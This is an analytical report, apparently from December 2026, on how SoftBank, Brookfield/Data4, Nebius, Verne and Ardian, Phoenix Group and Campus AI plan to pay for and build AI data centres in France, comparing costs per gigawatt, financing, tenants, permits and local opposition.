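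As for the complaint about regulations, PINM status for the campus would let the state change the local land-use plan itself, but residents would have less say over it. Residents may also doubt that the state is neutral. The prefect of the Somme, Rollon Mouchel-Blaisot, represents the government there, and prefects normally decide on environmental permits for large industrial sites. On the day SoftBank announced the campus, he praised it as a major investment with significant economic and social benefits. He also said that state officials had given the local authority rigorous and independent advice.

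Local elected leaders have also supported the plan. Alain Desfosses, president of Somme Sud-Ouest, said the project had to benefit residents, and cited the endowment fund and the community spaces as evidence that it would. His authority prepared the site, ran both searches for an operator and chose the winner, so it has a strong interest in seeing the campus built.

By the autumn the opposition had spread beyond the village. In September, La Lettre's *La fronde anti-data centers s'organise en France* (2026) reported that associations, residents' collectives and non-governmental organisations were trying to coordinate nationally, after the industry lobby France Datacenter had got ahead of them. They had chosen SoftBank's project as a symbolic target. Three weeks later, Socialter's *Data Centers* reported that campaigns against very large data centres were intensifying across France.

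These campaigns had not visibly delayed SoftBank by December. They may matter more once the company applies for permits, because opponents can then challenge specific decisions in court.

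## How SoftBank would pay for the plan

By December 2026, SoftBank had not said how it would pay for its French data centres. It had published no figure for its own contribution and named no lender or customer. It had named partners, including its affiliate SB Energy, Sesterce at Le Bosquel, EDF at Bouchain and Schneider Electric in Dunkirk, but had not said what any of them would invest.

Yoshimitsu Goto, SoftBank's chief financial officer, presented the French plan to investors on 6 August and called it a highlight of the quarter, according to a transcript, *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call*. He described the sites and the power supply but did not say where the money would come from. The accompanying slides, SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026), list $18.5 billion of committed investments: $10 billion for OpenAI, $5.4 billion for the robotics business of the Swiss company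 ABB and $3.1 billion for DigitalBridge, an American asset manager specialising in data centres.

France is missing from that list, two months after Macron called the first three gigawatts certain. But the list covers purchases of companies and shares, and it also leaves out the American data centres on which SoftBank was already spending billions, so France's absence is weaker evidence than it looks.

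### What the money would buy

SoftBank has not said whether its budget of about €15 billion per gigawatt includes the chips, but other French projects give a good indication. All but one of those below come from the Choose France list. The exception is a 400 MW venture between the French telecoms company Orange and the New Zealand investment manager Morrison, reported in July in *Orange and Morrison plan EUR 3bn French data centre venture* (Stan, 2026).

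| Project | Capacity (MW) | Announced cost (€ billion) | € billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Group, first phase near Lyon | 18 | 0.1 | about 6 |
| Orange and Morrison | 400 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Verne and Ardian | 500 | 5 | 10 |
| SoftBank, first phase | 3,100 | 45 | 14.5 |
| SoftBank, full plan | 5,000 | 75 | 15 |
| Nebius, Béthune | 240 | 8 | 33 |

Brookfield has not said how much of its €10 billion of new money is for Data4's 700 MW site at Escaudain. Spending there would be about €7 billion per gigawatt if the site received half the money and about €14 billion if it received all of it, which is still slightly less than SoftBank's figure.

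The cheaper projects probably consist of buildings, electrical equipment and cooling, with customers installing their own hardware. Nebius's figure probably includes the chips. If so, a gigawatt costs roughly €6 billion to €10 billion without chips and €33 billion with them, so the computing equipment accounts for €23 billion to €27 billion. This estimate is rough because the €33 billion figure comes from a single project and the €3 billion behind the Orange venture may not be its full cost.

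SoftBank's figure is much closer to the cost of an empty data centre than to the cost of one filled with computing hardware. Goto's August presentation supports this reading. He said a new processor from Arm, the British chip designer that SoftBank controls, could save up to $10 billion of investment per gigawatt compared with the standard type. That is a sales claim, and it covers only the general-purpose processors, not the more expensive AI chips used alongside them. But if one component can save that much, all the hardware together must cost more than $10 billion, or about €9 billion, per gigawatt. Subtracting €9 billion from SoftBank's €14.5 billion would leave less than €6 billion for the land, building, power and cooling, which is about what the cheapest project in the table costs.

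The €45 billion therefore almost certainly excludes most of the chips. It may include some hardware, or SoftBank may have allowed for denser cooling, construction inflation up to 2031 and overruns. Any of these would help explain why its sites cost about 50% more per gigawatt than Verne's.

### Who would buy the chips

At Nebius's cost per gigawatt, the first phase would cost about €103 billion once filled with chips, €58 billion more than SoftBank has announced. The full 5 GW would cost about €167 billion. SoftBank has not said who would provide the extra money, which is needed before the sites can do any computing.

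The simplest arrangement would be for SoftBank to lease the buildings to a large AI or cloud company that brings its own chips. SoftBank's announced budget would then cover most of its share of the work.

Alternatively, a company linked to SoftBank could buy the chips and rent out computing by the hour or under longer contracts. SoftBank and its Japanese mobile subsidiary are setting up such a business, SB Neo, in the United States. SB Energy would supply the powered buildings, and a separate company would sell the computing. In France, Sesterce could play that role at Le Bosquel, since it already runs AI chips. It would need to raise far more money than a landlord would, about €23 billion to €27 billion for a one-gigawatt site.

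SoftBank's announcement fits either arrangement. The company promised to "develop and operate" the capacity, and its list of expected users includes both cloud providers, who usually bring their own hardware, and universities and public bodies, who usually don't.

### Why the tenant matters to lenders

Developers usually pay for sites of this size through project finance. They set up a separate company to own the data centre, and a customer signs a long lease with it. Banks then lend against the future rent. These loans are non-recourse, meaning that if the project fails, the lenders can seize the site but have no claim on the developer's other assets. In August Goto described SB Neo's financing in these terms and said it would depend on the credit of its customers.

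SoftBank follows this order in the United States. OpenAI has signed a lease at SoftBank's site in Milam County, Texas, and Goto said construction of the first building was on schedule. In August, SoftBank was in the final stage of lease negotiations for a much larger 10 GW campus in Pike County, Ohio, and expected to start building before the end of the year.

No company has publicly agreed to lease any of the French sites. OpenAI is an obvious candidate because SoftBank is one of its largest shareholders and already its landlord in Texas. But leasing to OpenAI would concentrate SoftBank's risk. If OpenAI ran into trouble, SoftBank would lose rent in France while its OpenAI shares, which it has borrowed against, fell in value.

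Attracting tenants can also be expensive. SoftBank's subsidiary Energy Global has granted warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, as incentives under data-centre leases where it is the landlord. SoftBank Group valued the resulting liability at ¥1.05 trillion (about €5.7 billion at that month's exchange rate) at the end of June, up ¥468 billion in three months. SoftBank has not said whether it would offer similar terms in France.

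With a strong tenant, SoftBank's own share of the cost could be modest. If lenders advanced 70% of the €45 billion, SoftBank and its partners would have to provide €13.5 billion, or about €2.7 billion a year over five years. SoftBank could easily afford this, since it invested $30 billion in OpenAI in three equal payments during 2026.

Such a split might also explain why an earlier report gave a much smaller figure. In mid-May, Daily Sabah's *SoftBank profit jumps on AI investments gain on OpenAI bet* relayed a Bloomberg story that Son was considering investing several billion dollars in France. About three weeks later he announced €75 billion. The smaller figure may have been SoftBank's own money and the larger one the full cost of construction, or the plan may have grown.

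SoftBank has some power supply to show tenants and lenders. Goto said in August that the French government had designated Le Bosquel a fast-track project, which secured 1 GW and a quicker grid connection.

### What SoftBank owns and owes

SoftBank Group is an investment company whose wealth is mostly shares in other companies. It can pay for new projects by selling those shares, borrowing against them or borrowing on its own credit. In June, Arm made up about 60% of the value of its holdings, so SoftBank's ability to borrow depends heavily on Arm's share price.

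SoftBank's main measure of safety is the loan-to-value ratio, which divides its net debt by the value of its holdings. It aims to keep this ratio below 25% in normal times and 35% in a crisis. The table combines the August slides with September figures from 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026), a Japanese news report on the half-year accounts.

| End of month, 2026 | Holdings minus net debt (¥ trillion) | Loan-to-value | Available cash (¥ trillion) |
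|---|---|---|---|
| March | 40.1 | 17.0% | 3.5 |
| June | 72.3 | 13.0% | 2.3 |
| September | 59.8 | 15.9% | 5.0 |

The September figures imply holdings of about ¥71 trillion and net debt of ¥11.3 trillion, so SoftBank could borrow a further ¥6.5 trillion, or about €35 billion, before reaching its 25% limit. This is less than the cost of the French first phase, although SoftBank could borrow somewhat more if it counted the new sites as assets. If its holdings lost a fifth of their value, it could borrow only about €16 billion. SoftBank could not comfortably pay for the whole first phase with its own debt, so it needs outside lenders or investors.

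SoftBank's method also makes the ratio look lower, because it leaves out loans secured on shares, such as a ¥3.2 trillion loan against its Arm stake, and counts only half of some bonds as debt. Without these adjustments, June's ratio would have been about 18.5%. One reason to leave out the share-backed loans is that the lenders can claim only the pledged shares. The Arm loan was also small compared with SoftBank's ¥53 trillion stake, although the company later borrowed another $5 billion against the stake.

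SoftBank and its financing subsidiaries owed ¥18.8 trillion (about €101 billion) in June, before any adjustment or deduction for cash. The rating agency S&P rates its debt BB+, one step below investment grade, so SoftBank pays more to borrow and some funds cannot buy its bonds. S&P raised its outlook from negative to stable in July. The Japanese agency JCR rates it higher, at A, but with a negative outlook. Across the wider group, which includes Arm and the mobile business, financing costs more than doubled to ¥791 billion in the six months to September.

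OpenAI is the main reason for the borrowing. In October, SoftBank completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI, bringing its total spending on the company to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%. At the end of September, before the last $10 billion payment, SoftBank valued its stake at $99.6 billion, a paper gain of $45 billion. That gain had not changed for two quarters. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, and a listing would make it easier for SoftBank to sell some of them. Asked in August about press reports that the listing would be delayed until 2027, Goto said he could not comment on the timing.

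Lenders' willingness to lend to SoftBank has varied. On 10 June, less than two weeks after the French announcement, FW.MEDIA's *Les marchés adorent l'IA, les créanciers beaucoup moins* (2026) reported that the company was struggling to raise $6 billion. By August it had arranged to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. Over the six months to September, the whole group raised ¥17.2 trillion and repaid ¥9.7 trillion. The amount raised was about twice the cost of the first phase in France, but much of it replaced older debt.

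### The November loss

SoftBank reported a net loss of ¥1.1 trillion, about $7 billion, for July to September, compared with a profit of ¥2.5 trillion in the same quarter of 2025 (Kageyama, 2026, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, Associated Press). The loss was SoftBank's first in nearly two years. Analysts had expected a small profit.

A charge of $3.7 billion for power equipment in the United States equalled about half of it. A subsidiary had reserved factory capacity and equipment for AI data centres, then changed its plans. According to 日本時事新聞, $2.85 billion of the charge was for deposits SoftBank could not recover, and nearly $0.9 billion was for changing or settling contracts. In return, the suppliers promised conditional discounts of up to $2.1 billion on purchases over the next ten years.

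SoftBank had ordered too many gas turbines. Begeek's *Le boom de l'IA piège SoftBank dans un investissement colossal* (2026) reports that it had put down deposits on more than 13 GW of turbines but needed about 9.2 GW for its large gas-fired power project. SoftBank told investors the charge had nothing to do with the Ohio campus, which is consistent with the excess order if the charge came from equipment beyond what Ohio needed. Goto said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment and now had to reassess whether it had chosen the best.

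The French plan would avoid this risk. Goto said in August that developers in the United States and Japan often have to build a power station along with the data centre, which doubles the investment. In France, SoftBank expects to use existing nuclear power from the grid. A large loss on American turbines could make the French sites more attractive to the company. But the charge also shows that SoftBank is willing to commit billions to a scarce resource before it knows exactly what it needs, and it prepared its French pledge in two months.

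The fall in AI shares is a bigger threat to the French plan than the turbine loss. Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026), a Dow Jones report, noted that SoftBank's shares had more than halved since their peak in June. In August, Goto had described the company's low debt ratio as "even too safe" and suggested that it might need to invest more. In November, he said that this was not the time to invest aggressively, citing falling share prices and the higher premiums lenders were demanding from companies.

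He was not speaking specifically about France, where most of the spending would come later, once SoftBank had permits and contractors. A cautious 2027 would still matter, because SoftBank would need to start large-scale construction that year to meet Macron's timetable. Analysts at the Australian bank Macquarie were less worried about the longer term. They expected AI demand to keep supporting SoftBank and considered its balance sheet resilient.

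### SoftBank's record on large commitments

SoftBank has a good record of paying what it promised to OpenAI. In February 2026 it committed $30 billion in three equal payments, and it made each one on the planned date (1 April, 1 July and 1 October), largely with borrowed money. More than 30 banks and other institutions joined a temporary loan facility of $40 billion, and SoftBank drew the whole of the second payment from it on the day the money was due, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). By mid-September it had repaid everything it had drawn, ahead of schedule, mostly by taking out other loans and raising money on its Intel shares.

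This is good evidence that SoftBank can raise very large sums quickly. It is weaker evidence that the company can build data centres quickly, because buying shares requires only money and a willing seller, while a data centre also needs land, permits, a grid connection and a tenant. SoftBank has been slower where it depends on these. On its results call in August 2025, seven months after the launch of Stargate in the United States, the company admitted that the programme was progressing more slowly than it had hoped. Alpha Spread's *SoftBank Group Corp*, a summary of the call, attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of choosing sites and coordinating the parties involved. France has tried to remove part of that difficulty by preparing sites in advance.

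SoftBank has since increased its spending in America, where it spent $6 billion on power and data-centre assets between April and June 2026. The Texas project had a tenant and a building under construction. SB Energy, which SoftBank has also chosen for France, has raised about $19 billion for projects since 2019 and has about 5 GW of power generation and storage in operation or under construction. The French first phase would cost about $51 billion, more than two and a half times what SB Energy has raised.

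SB Energy filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in May, which could give it more money to invest. DigitalBridge, which SoftBank bought on 30 September, could bring in outside investors who want to own data centres. SoftBank has not said that either company will fund the French sites, but they give it more ways to share the cost than it had when Son and Macron announced the plan. The American projects will compete for the same money, and the Texas site already has a signed tenant, while none of the French sites do.

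## Brookfield, Nebius, Verne and Phoenix

Four other foreign investors pledged a combined €27 billion at Choose France for about 1.9 GW of data centres. The projects are at very different stages. Nebius was due to open its first 60 MW in December 2026, while Verne had not named a site when it announced its campus.

### Brookfield's money and Data4

Brookfield (2025) pledged €20 billion by 2030 at the Paris summit, with up to €15 billion for data centres and €5 billion for related infrastructure such as power generation and data transmission. The data-centre money would go through Brookfield's Paris-based developer, Data4, which already had plans for more than 500 MW in France and wanted to triple that.

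Most of this money would come from Brookfield's clients, such as pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds, for whom it manages over $1 trillion. The €15 billion would come from several of its funds, according to Infrastructure Investor's *Brookfield's Data4 to invest €20bn in French AI infra* (2025).

Data4 can also use the same money more than once. It has split its business into GrowthCo, which builds new data centres, and StableCo, which holds finished ones. StableCo's sites in Paris, Madrid and Milan total 244 MW, according to Linklaters, a law firm that worked on the deals. StableCo's tenants already pay rent, so lenders see less risk. Of the €3.3 billion that Data4 borrowed in early 2025, €2.2 billion went to StableCo and €1.1 billion was a credit line for GrowthCo's new projects and acquisitions, according to Clifford Chance (2025), another law firm involved.

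Later that year Data4 sold most of StableCo, keeping 10% and continuing to run the sites. It can put the proceeds into new construction. Another Brookfield fund agreed with an affiliate to take 40.1%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brookfield Shifts Stake in European Data Centers to Affiliates* (2025). Because Brookfield was on both sides of that deal, the price is weak evidence of what an outsider would pay, but two outside investors, Arjun and Interogo, also bought stakes.

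StableCo's new debt is about €9 million per megawatt, at least as much as Data4 expects to spend per megawatt on its next large French campus. If lenders offered as much per megawatt against that campus once it was full, Data4 could recover its full construction cost. But such borrowing depends on tenants, and Data4 named none when it announced the campus. The €1.1 billion credit line, which serves projects across Europe, would cover less than a quarter of the cost.

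### Cambrai

Brookfield's pilot site is E-Valley, a logistics park on a former air base near Cambrai. In May 2025 the French Foreign Ministry announced plans for at least 300 MW there in the short term, with the aim of reaching 1 GW, for more than €10 billion. Work was to start in 2026. DC Byte, a company that tracks data-centre projects, expected the first phase to open at the end of 2027 or in early 2028.

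Cambrai appears to have fallen behind. Data Center Map's industry directory entry, *DATA4 Cambrai*, still listed it as planned in June 2026. That month Data4 described a 700 MW campus at Escaudain as its largest project in France. A 1 GW campus at Cambrai would be larger, so Data4 was probably counting only Cambrai's first 300 MW, or no longer treated the full gigawatt as a firm project.

### Escaudain

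Escaudain is a former steel town near Valenciennes. In December 2025 its local authority, La Porte du Hainaut, chose Data4 to redevelop the last large piece of wasteland left by the steelmaker Usinor. On 12 June 2026, eleven days after Choose France, Data4 (2026) confirmed that it would spend €5 billion on four data centres there. It planned another 12 months of studies and preliminary work, so it should have been about halfway through in December 2026.

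The first building would open from 2030, according to La Porte du Hainaut's *Annonce d'un projet majeur d'implantation d'un campus de data center* (2025). The authority describes the 700 MW as gross capacity, which includes cooling and other overheads. The site should draw 1.2 times as much power as its computers use, which leaves about 580 MW for the computers. The site would need 2,000 cubic metres of water a year, as much as a block of 40 flats.

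Data4 has secured a small part of the electricity it will need in France. It signed a 12-year contract with EDF for a 40 MW share of EDF's nuclear output, or about 230 gigawatt-hours a year. At full load, Escaudain alone would use more than 25 times that.

The job figures are hard to believe. Data4 and the local authority promise 2,400 permanent jobs, and the authority expects more than 2,000 employees on the site every day. The 2,400 jobs would amount to about 3,400 per gigawatt, twelve times SoftBank's figure. The campus would include a training and business centre, but that is unlikely to account for most of the difference. Business France calls these jobs indirect, which would normally mean they are at suppliers and other local businesses.

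### The other €5 billion

Brookfield raised its French pledge by €10 billion, and Escaudain was the only new site named alongside the increase. *Hauts-de-France*, a summary by the regional investment agency Nord France Invest, assigns the full €10 billion to Escaudain, but Data4's budget for the site is half that.

*Data4 Chosen for €5bn Data Center Project in Northern France* (Oladimeji, 2026) had already reported the €5 billion figure for Escaudain on 3 January, five months before Choose France, so the project's cost did not rise when Brookfield raised its pledge. Neither Business France nor Data4 explained what the other €5 billion was for.

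The money could pay for power and network equipment outside Data4's budget, since Brookfield set aside a quarter of its original pledge for such things. It could also be for Cambrai, because Business France describes the €30 billion as split between Cambrai and Escaudain. It can't be for filling Escaudain with chips, which would take roughly €16 billion to €19 billion at the hardware cost implied by Nebius's pledge.

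The simplest explanation is that Brookfield raised its spending limit without having projects for all of the money. The published budgets for Cambrai and Escaudain total a little over €15 billion, about what Brookfield had set aside for data centres in February 2025, before the increase. Data4 plans to invest more than €20 billion across Europe by 2030, less than Brookfield's €30 billion for France alone. At most €5 billion of the extra €10 billion therefore has a published site and budget.

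The regional agency seems to have made the opposite mistake in its own total. It lists Brookfield's pledge at €10 billion but puts all the pledges in Hauts-de-France at over €83 billion. With SoftBank at €45 billion and Nebius at €8 billion, the three largest pledges add up to €83 billion only if Brookfield's is counted as €30 billion. Brookfield had announced most of that €30 billion the year before.

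### Nebius at Béthune

Nebius is developing a former Bridgestone tyre factory in Béthune, west of Lille, with a French company, Azur Datacenter. According to Data Center Map, Azur bought the factory in September 2025 and Nebius took a lease in February 2026. Another directory, Baxtel, lists Nebius as the building's owner in its entry *Nebius*. The lease is more plausible because it fits the record of Azur's purchase and the regional agency's description of a partnership.

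The project is well ahead of the others but behind its original schedule. In February the company expected to open the first capacity by late summer and about 120 MW, roughly half the site, by the end of the year (Reuters, *Amsterdam-based AI firm Nebius to build 240MW data centre near Lille, France*, 2026). In June the regional agency still expected 120 MW in 2026, after a first stage of about 27 MW. By late October the plan was to open 60 MW in December (Mestayer, *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d'euros pour son data center*, 2026).

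Unless Nebius adds more capacity in December, it will end the year with half of what it promised. Opening 60 MW within 15 months of Azur buying the factory would still be quick. The rest would follow by 2027 according to Business France, or by 2027 or 2028 according to Nord France Invest's *Dutch company Nebius is setting up the first AI data center* (2026).

The power supply may determine how quickly the site can expand. The factory's existing electrical equipment makes the first stages possible, and the regional agency writes that a nearby gas network could support some later stages until the site has its full electricity supply. The details were not final in June. If Nebius generates power from gas, part of the site will temporarily run without the low-carbon electricity that is France's main selling point.

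Mestayer also reported that Nebius had raised another €250 million for Béthune. That is about 3% of the €8 billion total, or an eighth of what the first 60 MW would cost if spending were spread evenly across the site. Nebius can't easily pay the rest out of profits. Sterling wrote for Reuters that its loss widened in the last quarter of 2025, despite a leap in revenue, because it was spending heavily on new capacity.

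Nvidia is both an investor in Nebius and its main supplier. In March 2026 it agreed to invest $2 billion in Nebius as part of a partnership to install more than 5 GW of Nvidia systems by the end of 2030, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026). Nebius will spend some of that money on Nvidia chips. The arrangement helps Nebius obtain scarce hardware, but the investment is weaker evidence of demand than the same sum from an investor that doesn't sell to Nebius.

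Béthune also has to compete with Nebius's other sites for money and hardware. According to The Energy Mag's *Nebius Plans 310 MW AI Data Center in Finland*, the company is planning a larger 310 MW campus in Finland, and it counts Béthune's 240 MW among more than 750 MW of power it has under contract in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

### Developers and AI cloud companies

A developer such as Data4 is a landlord. Its tenants pay for the space and power they reserve, often under leases of ten years or more, and usually install their own servers. Data4 rents out anything from a single rack to a whole building designed for one customer.

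An AI cloud company such as Nebius owns servers and rents out computing time, for anything from a few hours to several years, but it does not have to own the building. If the lease at Béthune is as listed, Azur is Nebius's landlord there. At its existing site in Mäntsälä, Finland, Nebius runs Nvidia's GB300 systems, each a cabinet of 72 AI chips working together, and it planned to offer the next generation later in 2026.

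Data4's €5 billion for Escaudain almost certainly excludes the servers, which its tenants would choose and pay for, while Nebius's €8 billion probably includes them.

The two businesses also carry different risks. A developer's main risk is an empty building, which it can reduce by waiting for a tenant before starting each one. The building should last for decades and can house several generations of chips. An AI cloud company has most of its money in chips that lose value as faster ones come out, whether or not customers are using them. It earns more when computing is scarce, but a fall in prices hurts it sooner. Delays also cost it more if it has already bought the hardware.

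The announcements for Béthune name no customers. Nebius could serve many small customers there or let one large AI company take most of the capacity. A single long contract would make borrowing easier, but it would leave less computing for the French companies and researchers the government hopes to supply.

### Verne and Ardian

Verne is a British data-centre company that Ardian, a French private-investment firm, bought in 2024. The pledge therefore counts as foreign investment, although Verne's owner is in Paris. When the two companies announced their 500 MW campus near Paris, they named no site or customers and did not say how much of the €5 billion would come from Ardian and how much from lenders.

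Business France expects about 250 MW of the campus's 500 MW by 2030 and gives no date for the rest. Choose Paris Region's *20 investissements directs étrangers pour plus de 7 milliards d'euros* (2026), a press release from the regional investment agency, mentions the full 500 MW and the year 2030 without specifying that only half is expected by then. Verne's maximum of €5 billion makes up around 70% of the total in the release's title.

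The companies call the campus an "AI Gigafactory". The European Union uses the same term for very large computing centres that it plans to help finance, but neither announcement mentions EU money. Business France says the companies are working with national and local authorities and with French industrial and financial companies, which it doesn't name. Ardian is an investment firm that owns a developer, Verne, just as Brookfield owns Data4. Their project was at an earlier stage than Data4's, which had a site, a local partner and a completed feasibility study by June.

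### Phoenix Group

Phoenix Group is a cryptocurrency-mining company listed in Abu Dhabi. Mining bitcoin requires large amounts of cheap power and buildings full of specialised computers, so several mining companies have moved into AI data centres. But AI customers need faster networks, better cooling and a power supply that almost never fails, whereas a bitcoin mine can switch off for a few hours and lose only those hours' income.

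The €100 million campus near Lyon is the only French project that Phoenix and its partner DC Max have described. It would provide 18 MW of the roughly 500 MW covered by their €4 billion figure, so they would need about 27 more campuses of that size to reach the total. They also want about 500 MW more elsewhere in Europe.

The larger figure implies a higher cost per megawatt after the first phase, rising from about €6 million at Lyon to about €8 million for the other 480 MW or so. Phoenix may expect later sites to be more expensive, or it may have used a round figure for the whole programme. Business France gives no locations for the later sites and no opening date for Lyon.

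The first phase is plausible on its own. An 18 MW campus needs only modest funding and far less power than the sites in the north. If Phoenix builds it, the company will have a working example to show lenders and AI customers. But that example would be weak evidence that Phoenix could raise another €3.9 billion.

### How far the four have got

| Investor | Type of business | First stage | Share of its planned French capacity | Latest reported position |
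|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | AI cloud company | 60 MW, December 2026 | 25% | About to open (October 2026) |
| Brookfield, at Escaudain | Fund manager that owns a developer | First of four buildings, from 2030 | not given | Studies and preliminary work until mid-2027 (June 2026) |
| Verne and Ardian | Developer and its private-investment owner | 250 MW by 2030 | 50% | No site named (June 2026) |
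| Phoenix Group | Cryptocurrency miner with a data-centre partner | 18 MW, no date | 4% | Location given only as the Lyon region (June 2026) |

If Nebius opens on time, about 3% of the capacity in these four pledges will be running at the end of 2026. Nebius is ahead in large part because Azur was already converting the factory when it arrived, and the electrical equipment was in place. Nebius also has more reason to hurry than a landlord does, because it earns nothing from its chips until they are running.

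The same business model leaves Nebius more exposed to the fall in AI shares that made SoftBank cautious in November. Nebius still has most of the €8 billion to spend and depends on investors and lenders for much of it. Brookfield and Ardian can more easily wait because they can build in stages as tenants sign up. A weaker market would probably delay or shrink their campuses before it led them to cancel. For Data4, the first such decision should come around mid-2027, when the preliminary work at Escaudain is due to end.

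## Campus AI and the French share of the money

Campus AI is the only one of the six data-centre projects on the Choose France list with the French state as a shareholder. It is also much further along than most of the others. By the end of August 2026, its first campus, at Fouju, had a site, a grid contract, permits, a contractor and a customer.

### Who owns Campus AI

The four partners have not published their shares. When residents asked about them at public meetings in Fouju, the developers said they were a trade secret. Petitjean (2026), in *MGX, the shady Emirati fund behind France’s flagship “sovereign” data center project*, worked out the split from partly redacted filings in the French company register: 70% for MGX, 25% for Bpifrance, 4% for Nvidia and 1% for Mistral AI. French shareholders therefore own 26% of the company.

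MGX was Campus AI's sole owner in June 2025. The other three shareholders bought in that December, and all four put in more money in March 2026. Campus AI's chief executive, Thibaud Desfossés, is also an MGX executive. Bpifrance could still have influence if the shareholders' agreement gives it a veto over decisions such as a sale of the company or the choice of tenants, but the agreement is confidential.

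The partners haven't disclosed how much cash each has committed. If lenders covered 70% of an €8 billion first phase, the shareholders would have to provide €2.4 billion. On the reported split, MGX would pay about €1.7 billion, Bpifrance €600 million, Nvidia nearly €100 million and Mistral €24 million. Nvidia would probably recover its share many times over by selling chips to the campus or its tenants.

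### The Fouju site

Fouju is a village of 650 people about 55 km south-east of Paris. The campus would cover about 70 hectares of farmland next to the A5 motorway, in a business park owned by the local group of municipalities. The developers considered 55 sites in France and chose this one because it was large enough and close to very-high-voltage power lines. They plan about 12 data centres, each up to 20 metres high, and a building for training.

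In the fast-track contract of 26 January 2026, RTE committed to providing 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029, using equipment that could eventually carry 1,400 MW (RTE, 2026).

The planning process took about a year. The municipalities had to restart an inquiry into the land-use plan after ecologists found a protected bird, the corn bunting, on the site, and the developers changed the project's boundaries. The remaining steps are listed in Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from the group of municipalities:

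- 23 July 2026: approval of the new land-use plan
- 29 July: environmental permits for the first three data centres and a substation
- 28 August: building permit for the first phase
- September: planned start of work
- early 2028: planned opening of the first phase

These dates match the schedule the developers gave in 2025, so the project had not been delayed by the time it received its building permit. It is less clear whether construction began in September, because the same timeline puts the first phase's works in 2027 to 2028, and archaeologists were due to keep digging on 15 hectares until the end of 2026. Preparatory work in the autumn followed by the main construction in 2027 would fit both dates.

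On 1 June the government agency Business France described Fouju as "currently under construction", almost three months before Campus AI had a building permit. The company did have a builder by then. The French construction group Eiffage had won a contract worth more than €120 million for a 1.4 GW substation, roads and other shared works, according to its *Campus AI* (2026).

Residents are divided. The mayor, Jonathan Wochenmayer, expects millions of euros a year in tax for a municipality with an annual budget of €650,000, according to AFP's report in Terra Daily, *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. He also prefers the data centres to the other proposals for the land, which would have brought more traffic. The environmental group FNE 77 objects to the project's scale, and its chief, Jean-François Dupont, is particularly worried about pollution from 613 backup generators.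 Opponents had filed six legal challenges by late October, according to Blot's *Réduire l’empreinte environnementale et climatique d’un méga centre de données*. Under French law, such challenges don't stop construction unless a judge orders a suspension.

### What the €8 billion covers

The developers estimate that the whole campus will cost €30 billion to €50 billion, including €8 billion for the first phase. These figures come from *Bilan de la concertation* (Durand and Gillard, 2025), a report by two independent observers whom France's public-debate commission appointed to oversee the consultation.

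The €8 billion almost certainly includes chips. The regional environmental authority said the finished campus would use about 850 MW across 11 buildings, or about 77 MW each. Three buildings would need about 232 MW, close to the 240 MW that RTE will supply first. At €8 billion for 240 MW, the first phase would cost €33 billion per gigawatt, the same as Nebius's site at Béthune and more than twice SoftBank's figure.

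The total ranges widely because it depends on how much power the campus uses. At the same rate of €33 billion per gigawatt, a campus using 850 MW would cost €28 billion, and one using the full 1,400 MW would cost €47 billion.

The published breakdown of the €8 billion makes less sense. It assigns €4 billion to the three data centres and their computing equipment, and another €4 billion to a training building, a technical building and a temporary substation. But Eiffage is building the permanent substation, which has twice the capacity of the temporary one, under a contract worth little more than €120 million. More likely, the second €4 billion is mostly for computing equipment and was listed under the wrong heading.

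### Who will use the computing

Subsidiaries of Campus AI hold the permits to operate the first three buildings. Durand and Gillard report that cloud and AI companies from France, elsewhere in Europe or further abroad could rent or buy space in the later ones. Campus AI would therefore be mainly a developer and landlord, like Data4, although its first-phase budget includes hardware, so it may also buy some chips.

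Mistral, the only customer the company has named, reserved up to 200 MW of Campus AI's capacity in France on 1 June. If all of that is at Fouju, Mistral would take most of the site's first 240 MW but only 14% of the full 1,400 MW. The reservation may also cover other sites, since the partners promised Mistral capacity "across sites" in a statement reproduced in Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026).

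Mistral therefore matters to the project as a tenant, not as an owner. A long lease from Mistral would help Campus AI borrow, but the company hasn't published the length or price of the reservation, or said whether Mistral must pay if it doesn't use the space. Participants in the 2025 consultation worried that no future operator had made a firm commitment.

The tenants for the remaining 1,200 MW at Fouju could easily be American. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Petitjean, and has a partnership with Microsoft to finance data centres. None of these companies has publicly agreed to rent space there. Desfossés has said the test for the project is whether each gigawatt will "compound value in France, not simply flow through it", which will depend partly on who the tenants are.

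### The second site

The partners' 3 GW target leaves 1.6 GW for sites other than Fouju. In June they said they were about to choose a second site, but they did not give its capacity. Business France expects it to create 700 permanent jobs.

The announced €7.5 billion can't pay for all 1.6 GW, because that would be less than €5 billion per gigawatt, below even the cheapest data centre without chips on the Choose France list. At Fouju's apparent cost per megawatt, €7.5 billion would buy about 225 MW with chips. It is therefore probably the budget for a first phase about the size of Fouju's, which fits the partners' statement that the second site doubles their initial investment.

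Reaching 3 GW would cost about €100 billion at the same rate, including chips. The partners have priced only €15.5 billion of initial work at the two sites, so the 3 GW target is much less firm than the first phase at Fouju.

### Mistral's own data centres

Mistral is spending far more on computing it controls than its 1% stake in Campus AI is likely to cost. Its first large site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. Laurent (2026) reports in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* that the company borrowed $830 million (€722 million) in March 2026 to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for the site. The loan comes to about €52,000 per chip.

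Five of the seven lenders were French: Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, La Banque Postale and Natixis. The others were HSBC and the Japanese bank MUFG. Linklaters, which advised the lenders, called the loan Europe's first "limited recourse" financing of AI chips. The loan resembles the project finance developers use for buildings, except that the lenders keep a limited claim on the borrower's other assets.

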